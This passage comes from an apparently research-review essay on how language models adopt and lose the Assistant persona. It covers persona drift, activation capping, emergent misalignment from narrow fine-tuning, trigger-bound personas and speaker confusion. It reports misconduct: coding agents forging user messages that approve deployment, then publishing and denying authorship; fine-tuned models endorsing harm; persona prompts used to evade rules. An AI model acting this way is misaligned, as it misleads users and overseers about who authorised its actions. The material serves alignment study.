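Lu and colleagues then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations on each topic for each pairing of a tested model with a simulated user. The tested models stayed in the Assistant's normal range in coding and writing conversations. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, all three moved far from that range, whichever model played the user.

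These models had no system prompt, so fading attention to one can't explain the drift. If a control system weakened just from use, fifteen turns of coding should also cause drift. The difference between topics suggests that drift depends more on a conversation's content than on its length. It doesn't rule out a control system that handles ordinary requests but fails when a conversation pushes the model strongly away from its persona.

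To find out which messages caused drift, the researchers used another network to turn 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then fitted a formula that predicted the model's position on the axis from the latest message. The predictions explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply (*R*² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change from its previous reply (*R*² of 0.10).

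Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models close to the Assistant persona. Messages that moved them away included demands that they reflect on their own nature, requests to write in a particular voice, and emotional confessions, such as a user's description of hands that shook too badly to use a potter's wheel.

The researchers conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position. This would count against gradual exhaustion, in which each turn starts from the weakened state the last one left. It fits the inference account, since an emotional confession is evidence that the reply will come from a friend or therapist rather than a technical assistant.

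The low *R*² for change doesn't add much to this argument. Suppose the position depended only on the latest message and random noise, with an *R*² of 0.65. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest one would predict the change with an *R*² of about 0.33. In a real conversation, one sad message tends to follow another, so the position often stays about the same. If the effects of successive messages had a correlation of 0.55, the *R*² for change would fall to 0.10. But exhaustion at a steady rate would also give a low *R*² for change, since the position would fall by about the same amount each turn whatever the user wrote.

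A more serious problem with the high figure for position is that users' messages depend on the conversation so far, as the researchers note. A late message in a therapy-like conversation is likely to be more intimate than an early one, partly because the model has already replied in an intimate way. The message can therefore contain information about the topic, how long the conversation has lasted and how far the model has drifted, and some of its predictive power may come from this history. A better test would send the model an emotional message from late in one conversation at the start of a new one. If the latest message is what matters, the model should move just as far.

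One example comes close to the reverse test. A user told Qwen to play a broker who sells inside information, and Qwen's position on the axis dropped. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and the position returned to the Assistant's range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the attempts, although it had answered the earlier unethical questions every time. The model partly recovered as the conversation got longer, which exhaustion doesn't predict. But it still helped in the other half of the attempts, which suggests that earlier turns also matter, perhaps because the instruction to play the broker was still in the context.

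This partial return to the Assistant also resembles the basins of attraction in *Where is the Mind?*. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) links such states to the blogger nostalgebraist's view that developers never fully specified the Assistant as a character. On that view, a model fills the gaps with patterns from its training, and without a human partner it settles into the pattern that training reinforced most.

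### Activation capping

Models that had moved away from the Assistant were more likely to answer harmful requests. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question on the first turn, then a harmful request on the second. Qwen's distance from the Assistant on the first turn correlated moderately with harmful answers on the second. Qwen was about equally far from the Assistant when playing an angel or a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as a demon.

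To keep models near the Assistant, the researchers developed activation capping. If the projection of the activations *h* onto the axis *v* falls below a chosen limit τ, the method raises it to the limit:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection, and *v* has length 1. For example, suppose *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *h* = (1, 3) and τ = 5. The projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, which is 2 below the limit. The method therefore adds 2*v* to the activations, giving (2.2, 4.6), which has a projection of 5. If the projection had been 6, the minimum would have been 0 and the activations would not have changed. Ordinary steering would have added the same amount in both cases.

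The researchers applied capping at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it with 1,100 pairs of a harmful question and a system prompt that assigns a persona likely to answer it. Without capping, the models gave harmful answers to these prompts 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports the reduction as roughly 50% in its summary for general readers.

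These figures may be slightly optimistic, since the researchers compared many settings on the same kinds of tests and reported the best. Capping may also change many ordinary replies, although Anthropic says that it intervenes only when activations leave the normal range. The chosen limit was close to the Assistant's average position, so if ordinary replies are spread evenly around that average, about half of them would be below the limit. Most of the adjustments would be small, which may be why the test scores did not suffer.

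Persona prompts are also a different problem from drift, because they assign the harmful character openly. For drift, the researchers relied on a few example conversations. They replayed these with capping and kept the user's messages the same, so the messages can't explain the differences between the original and capped replies. In one conversation, a user became convinced they had awakened a conscious AI. Qwen originally called the user a "pioneer of the new kind of mind", but with capping it expressed reasonable doubt. In two others, a distressed user withdrew from other people. The original models encouraged this, and Llama endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, both models suggested reaching out to others.

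### Had a holding mechanism failed?

Capping would work even if the model had never had a mechanism that holds it near the Assistant, so the success of capping doesn't show that it replaces a failed mechanism of this kind. Suppose the model correctly infers from an intimate conversation that the next reply should come from a devoted companion. Capping would override that inference, much as Zhang and colleagues' gate can block a Chinese word regardless of what made it likely. In the Bayesian formula for personas, this would be like raising the prior odds of the Assistant whenever the evidence against it became too strong.

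Capping is weaker evidence of a damaged selector than the magnetic pulses that helped the South Tyrolean patient speak whichever language he intended. Capping always favours the Assistant, so it would push the model away from a pirate persona even if a user legitimately asked for a pirate's monologue. In this respect, it is more like removing the neurons that favoured English in Llama3-8B.

To show that a holding mechanism had failed, researchers would have to find the part of the network that normally moves the activations back towards the Assistant. They could then check whether it responds less strongly just before the model drifts. They could also disable it at the start of a conversation, when the context still clearly calls for the Assistant. If the model then left the persona without any prompting from the user, that would be strong evidence that something had been holding it there.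 Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers models to the Assistant, but this could mean that either the holding mechanism or the prior is weak.

### Long coding sessions and newer models

Coding conversations kept the Assistant persona stable in *The Assistant Axis*, but they lasted at most 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with the programming agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, some with thousands of steps. At various points they copied the session and asked an unrelated question in the copy, so that the question could not affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length.

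A model might name Python as its favourite programming language after a real session, but say that it has no preferences when asked after filler. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it resembled the usual Assistant. After one long session, the scores of 17 of 23 models differed by at least 0.3 points from their scores after filler. The difference ranged from almost nothing in Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.83 points in Claude Haiku 4.5.

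The effect did not grow with session length. Across all 57 sessions, it was present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. Agents shorten long sessions by replacing earlier text with a summary, but this made almost no difference to the effect over 169 such events. Real sessions in scrambled order or from a different project had about the same effect as the original. These results suggest that the model quickly picks up a manner of speaking from technical work in general. They don't fit the explanation that an instruction or control system gradually weakens.

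Whether this is a change of persona is debatable. The models nearly always identified themselves correctly, and naming a favourite language after hours of programming fits the character of a programming assistant. Whether the average effect was positive or negative also depended on which of five models was the judge, and the combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. The judges did agree on which models changed more, and measures that needed no judge, such as answer length and the number of hedging phrases, also showed a shift.

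Ding and colleagues could restore the usual manner with an exchange of about 78 tokens, but they did so by telling the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences, which practically dictates the answer the judge was looking for. When they measured whether models followed strict formatting rules, an exchange of the same form that didn't mention the persona worked equally well. The exchange therefore seems to be a general reminder to follow instructions.

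They also steered Qwen 3 32B along an axis like the one Lu and colleagues used, but this did not restore the behavioural score. The axis may not capture the change in manner that the questions detect, or their steering may have been too weak or in the wrong layers. Lu and colleagues had to adjust several layers at once to see useful effects.

Newer models still differ widely in how much they change. In tests that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.20 points, more than any model in the original comparison, while GPT-6 hardly changed and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. Outside researchers can't check whether these models also move along an Assistant Axis, because their developers don't release the activations. The three models in which Lu and colleagues found the axis were much smaller, and none used written reasoning in the experiments.

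## Training on a narrow task that brings out another persona

A persona shift within a conversation ends with the conversation, because the model's parameters have not changed. Training can change the default persona for every later conversation. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

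The 6,000 training examples were ordinary requests for help with Python programs. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The researchers then asked the trained model about other topics, such as how to make a quick buck, and had another model judge which answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to human values. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

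Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure answers. The other kept the insecure answers but had the user give a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The second control is more informative because the model learned to write the same code and only the apparent motive changed.

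Bayes' rule shows why the motive could matter. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than helpful start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious assistant is twice as likely as a helpful one to write an unrequested flaw. Ten examples of unrequested flaws multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes them about even. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would write it, so the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. The numbers are invented, but the persona selection model predicts this kind of contrast.

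The contrast is not universal. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each dataset, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after the unexplained insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. The first training step favoured misaligned answers more for the unexplained code, but only by about 7%.

### A persona bound to a cue

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure answers, and put an unusual marker in the requests that led to insecure ones. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the marker was present and aligned answers when it was not. The same parameters could therefore produce either persona, depending on a few tokens in the request.

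Developers can create such a cue by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

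The more a cue shifts a model from its default, the more a behaviour trained with that cue seems to stay confined to it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 versions of two small models. Each version learned one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from those under the default prompt. This distance correlated with how well the behaviour stayed confined to its training prompt, at 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

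They also changed this distance directly by teaching a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it did by default, then training it under the same prompt to flatter users. Without the first step, the model confirmed users' wrong answers 26.0 percentage points more often under the playful prompt than under others. The first step reduced this gap to 5.6 points, so the flattery had spread to other prompts.

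A cue can work through components that a model already uses to select an output mode. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models whose developers had planted three-word Latin sequences in the pre-training data to switch the output from English to French or German. In the 8-billion-parameter model, five of the ten attention heads that responded most to the French trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary French. For German, six of the ten were shared. Almost no overlap would be expected by chance. It is still unknown whether triggers for harmful personas also reuse existing components.

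### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, examined what the training had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down activations into a few active features, each with its own direction. It had learned 2.1 million features from the model's activations on pre-training text. The researchers picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

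In ordinary text, the strongest of these features responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts that assign a model a persona to get round its rules. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and lowering it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad, although misaligned answers began to appear only at a share somewhere between 25% and 75%.

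Training seems to bring out a mixture of personas. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm or satire. Raising the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while raising a satire feature did cause factual errors. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways depending on their training data, and none matched the effect of raising a single feature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) similarly found that models with the same overall misalignment rate can behave very differently.

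### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a named trait, such as evil, and looked for its direction in the activations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model answers the same questions under instructions that call for the trait and instructions that call for its opposite. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instructions. As with other steering directions, the persona vector is the difference between the two sets' average activations. Projecting a training dataset's activations onto it indicates in advance which way training will shift the persona.

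To prevent a shift, Chen and colleagues added the evil vector to the activations during training and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards evil, training has to change the parameters less to fit evil examples. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a small Qwen model. Training on moderately evil examples raised its evil score to 34.3 out of 100 without the vector and to 1.3 with it. For more extreme examples, the scores were 91.7 and 33.3. A random vector of the same length hardly helped.

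Grant and colleagues found that the added vector reversed part of the training signal, so training pushed the model away from the trait instead of towards it. Cancelling this part weakened the protection but did not remove it. The method also affects what else the model learns. When the evil examples were all in capital letters, unprotected models wrote 99.4% of their text in capitals and protected models wrote 50.8%.

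Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, steered a model away from its misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. They suggest that the persona is only one part of how a model learns openly harmful advice. A simpler explanation is that steering away from the persona gave the model more to learn, just as steering toward it gives the model less to learn.

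### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting works like preventive steering, but uses an instruction instead of a vector. Tan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters, and added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When they put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure-code examples, the model still learned to write insecure code but became much less misaligned on other questions. A similar prompt that didn't mention flaws in the code didn't reduce this misalignment.

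The inference account explains this well, because a request for bad behaviour makes that behaviour weak evidence about the Assistant's character. A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation only after this training. A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, found that the more strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training, the better it protects the model against learning that trait.

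But inoculation can leave a persona in place for a cue to bring out. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. Without inoculation, models later asked to use this format said they were Hitler 31% of the time. Most models trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" rarely or never did so once the prompt was removed. The rate was nearly 100% when the researchers restored the prompt, and it was still substantial when they used the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

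That last result is hard to explain as a reasonable inference from the prompt, since a model that followed the prompt's meaning would have been less likely to play Hitler. The shared words seem to have acted as a trigger. However, with a different inoculation prompt for the same data, the persona returned only when the new prompt was very similar. Learning to associate a trait with any prompt at all also isn't enough. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, random sentences and neutral instructions left at least 95% of the evil behaviour in place.

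Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. The model learned from its own answers and wrote out its reasoning. Both practices seem to help, though neither completely removed the triggered misalignment in smaller tests.

### Weakened suppression or a changed inference?

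One possibility is that the harmful persona was active all along and fine-tuning weakened whatever suppressed it. The other is that fine-tuning changed which persona the model infers it should produce. They predict different results:

| | Weakened suppression | Changed inference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful features before training | Active but held down | Present, but need not be active |
| Requesting the bad behaviour | Protects only if the request itself lifts the suppression | Protects by explaining the behaviour |
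| Reversal by retraining | Slow if the model must rebuild the suppression | Quick, since good answers are evidence too |

Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* for a version of weakened suppression, in which fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training and the model returns to its behaviour before post-training. Post-training had made a Qwen model much less likely to produce the sentence "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me". Fine-tuning on insecure code brought the sentence's probability back close to its original high level.

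Drake and Eberstadt tested this by measuring how far training moved Qwen2.5-32B's activations back towards those of the model before post-training, and how far it moved them towards a misaligned persona. They trained some versions by changing all the parameters and others with LoRA, which trains a small addition to them. Every version that started from the post-trained model moved back by a similar amount, including those trained on secure code. Only the LoRA version trained on insecure code moved towards the persona. It gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% when all the parameters were changed using the same data.

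General erosion therefore isn't enough to produce the harmful persona. This counts strongly against Giordani's explanation, though a measure of average movement could miss damage to a small suppressing component. The result also comes from one family of models, and the researchers derived the persona direction partly from the versions they were comparing.

The harmful persona's features exist before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted an evil vector from the model OLMo-3 after 0.22% of its pre-training, and early vectors still steered the finished model. Nadaf had Qwen read identical answers from a speaker described as either reckless or cautious, and used the difference to find a small set of persona directions. Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the bad advice.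 Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

These experiments show that the model can represent a harmful persona, but not that the persona is constantly active. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that fine-tuning strengthens features linked to deception and manipulation and weakens those linked to the Assistant's identity. A change in which persona the model infers would explain both effects. Weakened suppression could also explain the first, if suppression normally acts before the layer where researchers measure the features.

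Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It misbehaved in a few narrow areas but was not broadly misaligned, which is more direct evidence that safety training does not hold back an already active malicious persona. Fine-tuning on bad advice affected this version about as much as the ordinary one. Under reinforcement learning, however, versions of the reasoning model o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than safety-trained versions, so safety training does provide some resistance.

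Overall, the evidence favours the explanation that narrow training changes the model's inference about which persona to adopt, though learned cues are also important. Some of the reasoning models named a new character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

### Reversal by retraining

Wang and colleagues quickly reversed most of the misalignment in the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs by retraining it on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Retraining it instead on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had reversed the broad persona more completely than the narrow skill.

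We'd expect this result if good answers act as evidence about the Assistant, but it could also happen if the suppression was only slightly weakened. The result also doesn't prove that the harmful persona is harder to install than to remove, because 6,000 was the number of examples used, not the minimum needed.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, dispute that this misalignment is easy to reverse. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned a second time. Studies of retraining therefore need to control for the style of the new answers.

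Retraining can also reverse misalignment in only some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues retrained an insecure-code model on 10,000 helpful conversations. The model then passed the standard test but gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when asked to answer in Python strings. MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment in chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

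### Is there an evil persona at all?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that models trained on a narrow task adopt a general evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers tended to be less evil the further the question's activations were from those of the training data (an average correlation of −0.73). Models that were instead given a system prompt telling them to be evil showed no consistent pattern. When the researchers reworded training data as code or advice while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

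This is good evidence against a persona that appears equally in every context, but not against one that depends on cues, because a question that resembles the training data may itself be the cue. The comparison with system prompts is also uneven, because an instruction to be evil is present for every question, even those unlike the training data.

Harmless data can have a similar effect, which is another problem for the evil-persona explanation. *Position* (2026) reports misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers after training on unusual tastes in art and music, and in 4.5% after training on a fondness for toilet humour and the like. Tan and colleagues suggest that models associate odd tastes with malice. Consistent with this, the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt reduced the effect of their own dataset of unpopular tastes. Alternatively, training on anything unlike the Assistant may make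 the model less likely to adopt that persona.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a third explanation, in which fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep personas distinct. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving the answers it gives to questionnaires when playing many different characters. If the Assistant still became harmful, a loss of distinct personas could not be the cause.

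### Comparison with a change of dominant language

Schooling had made English the stronger language for Goldrick and Gollan's Spanish-English readers. Experience, rather than injury, had changed which language came more easily, and they could still speak both.

Emergent misalignment resembles this more than it resembles the Italian engineer's loss of control. The engineer knew he was using the wrong language, whereas fine-tuning changes how models describe themselves. According to a study that Dubiński and colleagues cite, models rate themselves as more harmful after training that makes them misaligned, and as less harmful after retraining. A persona that appears only with a marker is like a language that a bilingual speaks only with certain people.

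Instructions also have more effect on a fine-tuned model than they had on the engineer. Zhao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to accept every harmful request. When a system prompt told it to refuse them, it still accepted 26.2%. A bilingual person whose dominant language has changed can normally speak the other language when told to, so the model's remaining failures don't fit the comparison. They may come from imperfect control, or from a new default too strong for one instruction to override.

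## Outputs in which the assistant character breaks down

Sometimes the Assistant character breaks down and no other character replaces it, whereas a model fine-tuned on insecure code still answers as a character, even if a malicious one. The model may continue a computer program instead of replying, contradict itself within one answer, or write the user's next message. Whatever selects the output mode may have failed, or it may have worked normally on an ambiguous cue. It may also have selected the Assistant correctly, but the model then portrayed the character poorly.

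### A message that looks like part of a program

Marks and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.5 responded to a message containing only "{prompt}". Programmers use a word in braces as a placeholder that a program later replaces with real text. Claude closed a quotation and wrote many lines of Python, starting with code that sends a prompt to a model. A helpful assistant would have pointed out that the placeholder had not been filled in.

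They attribute this to the format of the conversation. Anthropic's standard format puts "Human" before the user's message and "Assistant" before the reply. A Python script that calls Claude could contain the same two words around the same placeholder, so the text fits both a real chat and a script.

Bayes' rule shows how one odd message could make a text more likely to be a script than a chat. As an invented example, suppose the odds of a script start at 1 to 10,000. Real users hardly ever send this placeholder, so suppose it is 100,000 times as likely to appear in a script as in a chat. The odds are then 10 to 1 in favour of a script. On this explanation, the selector worked normally and the cue was ambiguous.

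### Three dashes

Marks and colleagues did not vary the message to test their explanation. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026), a post on the personal blog Austin's Nerdy Things, examined a similar failure. The blogger had Opus 5 itself run and analyse about 1,370 requests. In Markdown, a notation for formatting text, three dashes make a dividing line. When sent three dashes and no system prompt, Opus 5 often wrote a whole document, such as a short story about a map-maker. The replies to ten identical requests ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens. When sent two dashes, which have no such meaning, it replied that the message looked empty.

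The model was continuing the user's text. When a document header ended in the word "post", some replies began with "_id" or "_title", which turned the user's last word into "post_id" or "post_title". When a sentence broke off at "The quick brown fo", Opus 5 replied in all 12 attempts that the message seemed to have been cut off. But when a title inside a document header broke off mid-word, the model completed it.

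If the inference account is right, correcting the context should stop the failure, and it did. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 wrote documents in 7 to 10 of every 12 attempts. With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it still did so in 9 of 12. When the prompt also said that the model was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it never did so in 24 attempts. The short prompt already named the character, so the model had lacked evidence that a conversation was taking place. Written reasoning didn't help by itself (10 of 12), but together with the short prompt it reduced the failures to 1 of 12.

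In one reply from the same study, Opus 5 stayed in the right character and chose the right answer, but got stuck before giving it. It reasoned, in text the user could see, that the message was empty and that it should ask for clarification, and it drafted a suitable reply within about 1,500 characters. It then wrote "Done", "Final" and similar words on line after line, noted that it was in a loop, and gave the reply some 4,000 characters after drafting it. Highly repetitive output can also turn into text that resembles the training data, which Marks and colleagues interpret as the Assistant persona breaking down.

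### Denying that 3 + 5 = 8

Marks and colleagues also report that Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its written reasoning, the model checked the sum and found it correct. Its reply then began with "No" and called the equation incorrect, before saying that it was correct after all and apologising for the confusion.

To decide when a mistake counts against their account, they imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known better, but is portraying a character either way. The sentence would count against the idea that the text portrays a character only if it had some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. They attribute most strange mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", to the model's limited abilities.

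Limited ability can't explain this answer, because Haiku had already got the sum right. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model expects the Assistant to be knowledgeable but also to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They compare the model to an actor who has received inconsistent stage directions, which would mean that it chose the right character but played it badly.

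Competition between words would explain the reply just as well. "No" may have a learned advantage as the first word of such answers, much as Chinese tokens with long vectors have an advantage over better-fitting tokens. Once the reply contains "No", the words "is incorrect" are a likely continuation, and the arithmetic determines the output only after that. Having the model answer as other characters would test this. If the preference for "No" comes from the model's predictions about the Assistant, it should weaken when another character is speaking. If it persists, it probably comes from the form of the question.

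### How a model knows whose turn it is

A chat model can write either side of a conversation, so it needs to be told which side to write. Developers do this with turn markers, which are usually reserved special tokens. One marker opens a turn and names the speaker, and another closes it. To get a reply, the software adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model writes until it produces the closing marker, when the software stops it and waits for the user. A commenter on a post about Claude Code notes that without the markers the model would receive a single block of text with no sign of a conversation, and might well continue it as the user.

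*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) deliberately changes the speaker. After a question and an answer, it opens a user turn and has the same model write the user's next message. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains models for this role, and they also stop at the closing marker. The turn marker is therefore a strong cue for selecting a voice, and it can be changed without changing the model's parameters.

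But a model does not have to rely on the marker alone. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) points out that a very small network could identify the speaker from the markers, but models may learn other cues that usually match the markers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that assistant-like text without a marker produced the same internal representation of the speaker as random text marked as the assistant's.

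Some models also keep an internal record of which messages are their own. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) calls this record a self-index and locates it in certain coordinates of the activations. When the researchers wrote those coordinates into the activations for a user's message, the model claimed the message as its own. Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have a self-index even though their templates format the assistant's and user's messages the same way. Twelve other models had no self-index, so it can't be the only way models tell speakers apart.

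*Slot Machines* (2026) found that a model may represent speakers relative to whoever is speaking now. In its experiment, the user and the assistant took turns describing people or things. The same part of the activations held what the current speaker had mentioned earlier, whether the user or the assistant was speaking, and neither had a permanent place. If real conversations work this way, a mistake about the current speaker could also change which earlier remarks the model attributes to that speaker.

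### Assistants that write the user's message

In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code for the five worst errors in a draft article. Dwyer (2026) reports in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* that it found five real typos and then wrote, as though it were the user, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, it said that Dwyer had written the message. On another occasion, it asked whether to search for more flights, then answered as Dwyer, thanking itself and saying that Dwyer would check the remaining routes by hand.

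*Edward James Young's Shortform* describes the same fault in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 when Claude Code was monitoring training runs without supervision. Between checks, the agent wrote messages headed "Human:", some of which told it to monitor the runs differently, and it did. A commenter on the post had seen Claude invent a message approving a code change. When the commenter objected, Claude, unlike in Dwyer's case, agreed that the user hadn't written the message.

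In these failures, the model writes a user message during its own turn and then treats it as the user's. The content is easy to explain, because in almost any transcript the other person's answer follows a question such as "Want me to re-run?" If the model doesn't produce the marker that closes its turn, an answer in the user's voice is a likely continuation. But this doesn't explain why the marker was missing. The model had the opening marker for its own turn, so this could be a real failure of selection, a little like pathological language mixing in bilingual patients.

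The software could also be responsible, as it was when the agent Paul lost its persona description. Coding agents receive tool results and automated notices as well as messages from people, and one commenter on Young's post suggests that a format designed for three roles may not suit this mix. Dwyer argues in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026) that the bug is distinct from ordinary hallucination. That seems right, since the error is about who spoke, not about a fact in the world. The published cases show only the messages, and researchers would need the underlying tokens to tell whether the model or the software first misidentified the speaker.

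The second part of the failure fits the evidence that models identify speakers partly by style, since a sentence like "That's enough, thanks!" sounds like a user. In two of the responses collected by Austin's Nerdy Things, Opus 5 mistook its own text for a user's within a single reply. In one, it wrote a story in a user's voice about learning to make mooncakes for a grandmother, which broke off at "Am I". It then reasoned that the user's message had been cut off, guessed the rest of the question and gave advice on the dough.

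The label also affects how a model treats the text. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) changed only the marker for the text's source, and this affected how readily models pointed out errors. In Dwyer's case, the agent treated its own words as permission to publish.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* reports that "see the below" followed by a dividing line makes Opus 5 continue an unfinished user message. If the user then asks where the text came from, the model consistently answers that it was part of the user's message. The invented users write informally but use many of Claude's favourite expressions, such as "genuinely", although one commenter found the text more human than Claude's usual writing. In *What Claude Saw Below*, one such reply was a fictional dialogue with lines for both "Human" and "Assistant". Because the trigger refers to text that is missing, these cases are more like the three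 dashes than Dwyer's.

Models can also confuse speakers in audio. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its voice model GPT-4o had, in rare cases during testing, imitated the user's voice without being asked. TechRadar's *It's not an echo* describes a recording in which the model interrupts with "No!" and suddenly sounds like the user, even though the system prompt contained a sample of the voice it was supposed to use. OpenAI added separate classifiers to catch unauthorised voices, much as Zhang and colleagues added a gate to catch the wrong script. The classifiers block the error but don't fix whatever selects the voice.

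### The operating-system and shoggoth views

Two views differ on what remains when the Assistant character breaks down. On the operating-system view, as Marks and colleagues describe it, the model is a neutral engine that simulates characters, and any goals belong to the characters. Post-training changes how the engine simulates the Assistant. In a looser version of this view, post-training can also add simple mechanisms to the engine, such as a filter for forbidden content, but not new goals. The shoggoth view, named after an alien creature that a popular meme shows wearing a friendly mask, holds that the model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them.

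Marks and colleagues compare the shoggoth to an actor who could make Hamlet argue that actors should be paid more, except that the shoggoth's psychology need not be human. They also consider two intermediate views, that another human-like character might be playing the Assistant, or that the model might be following the plot of a story in which the Assistant is eventually corrupted.

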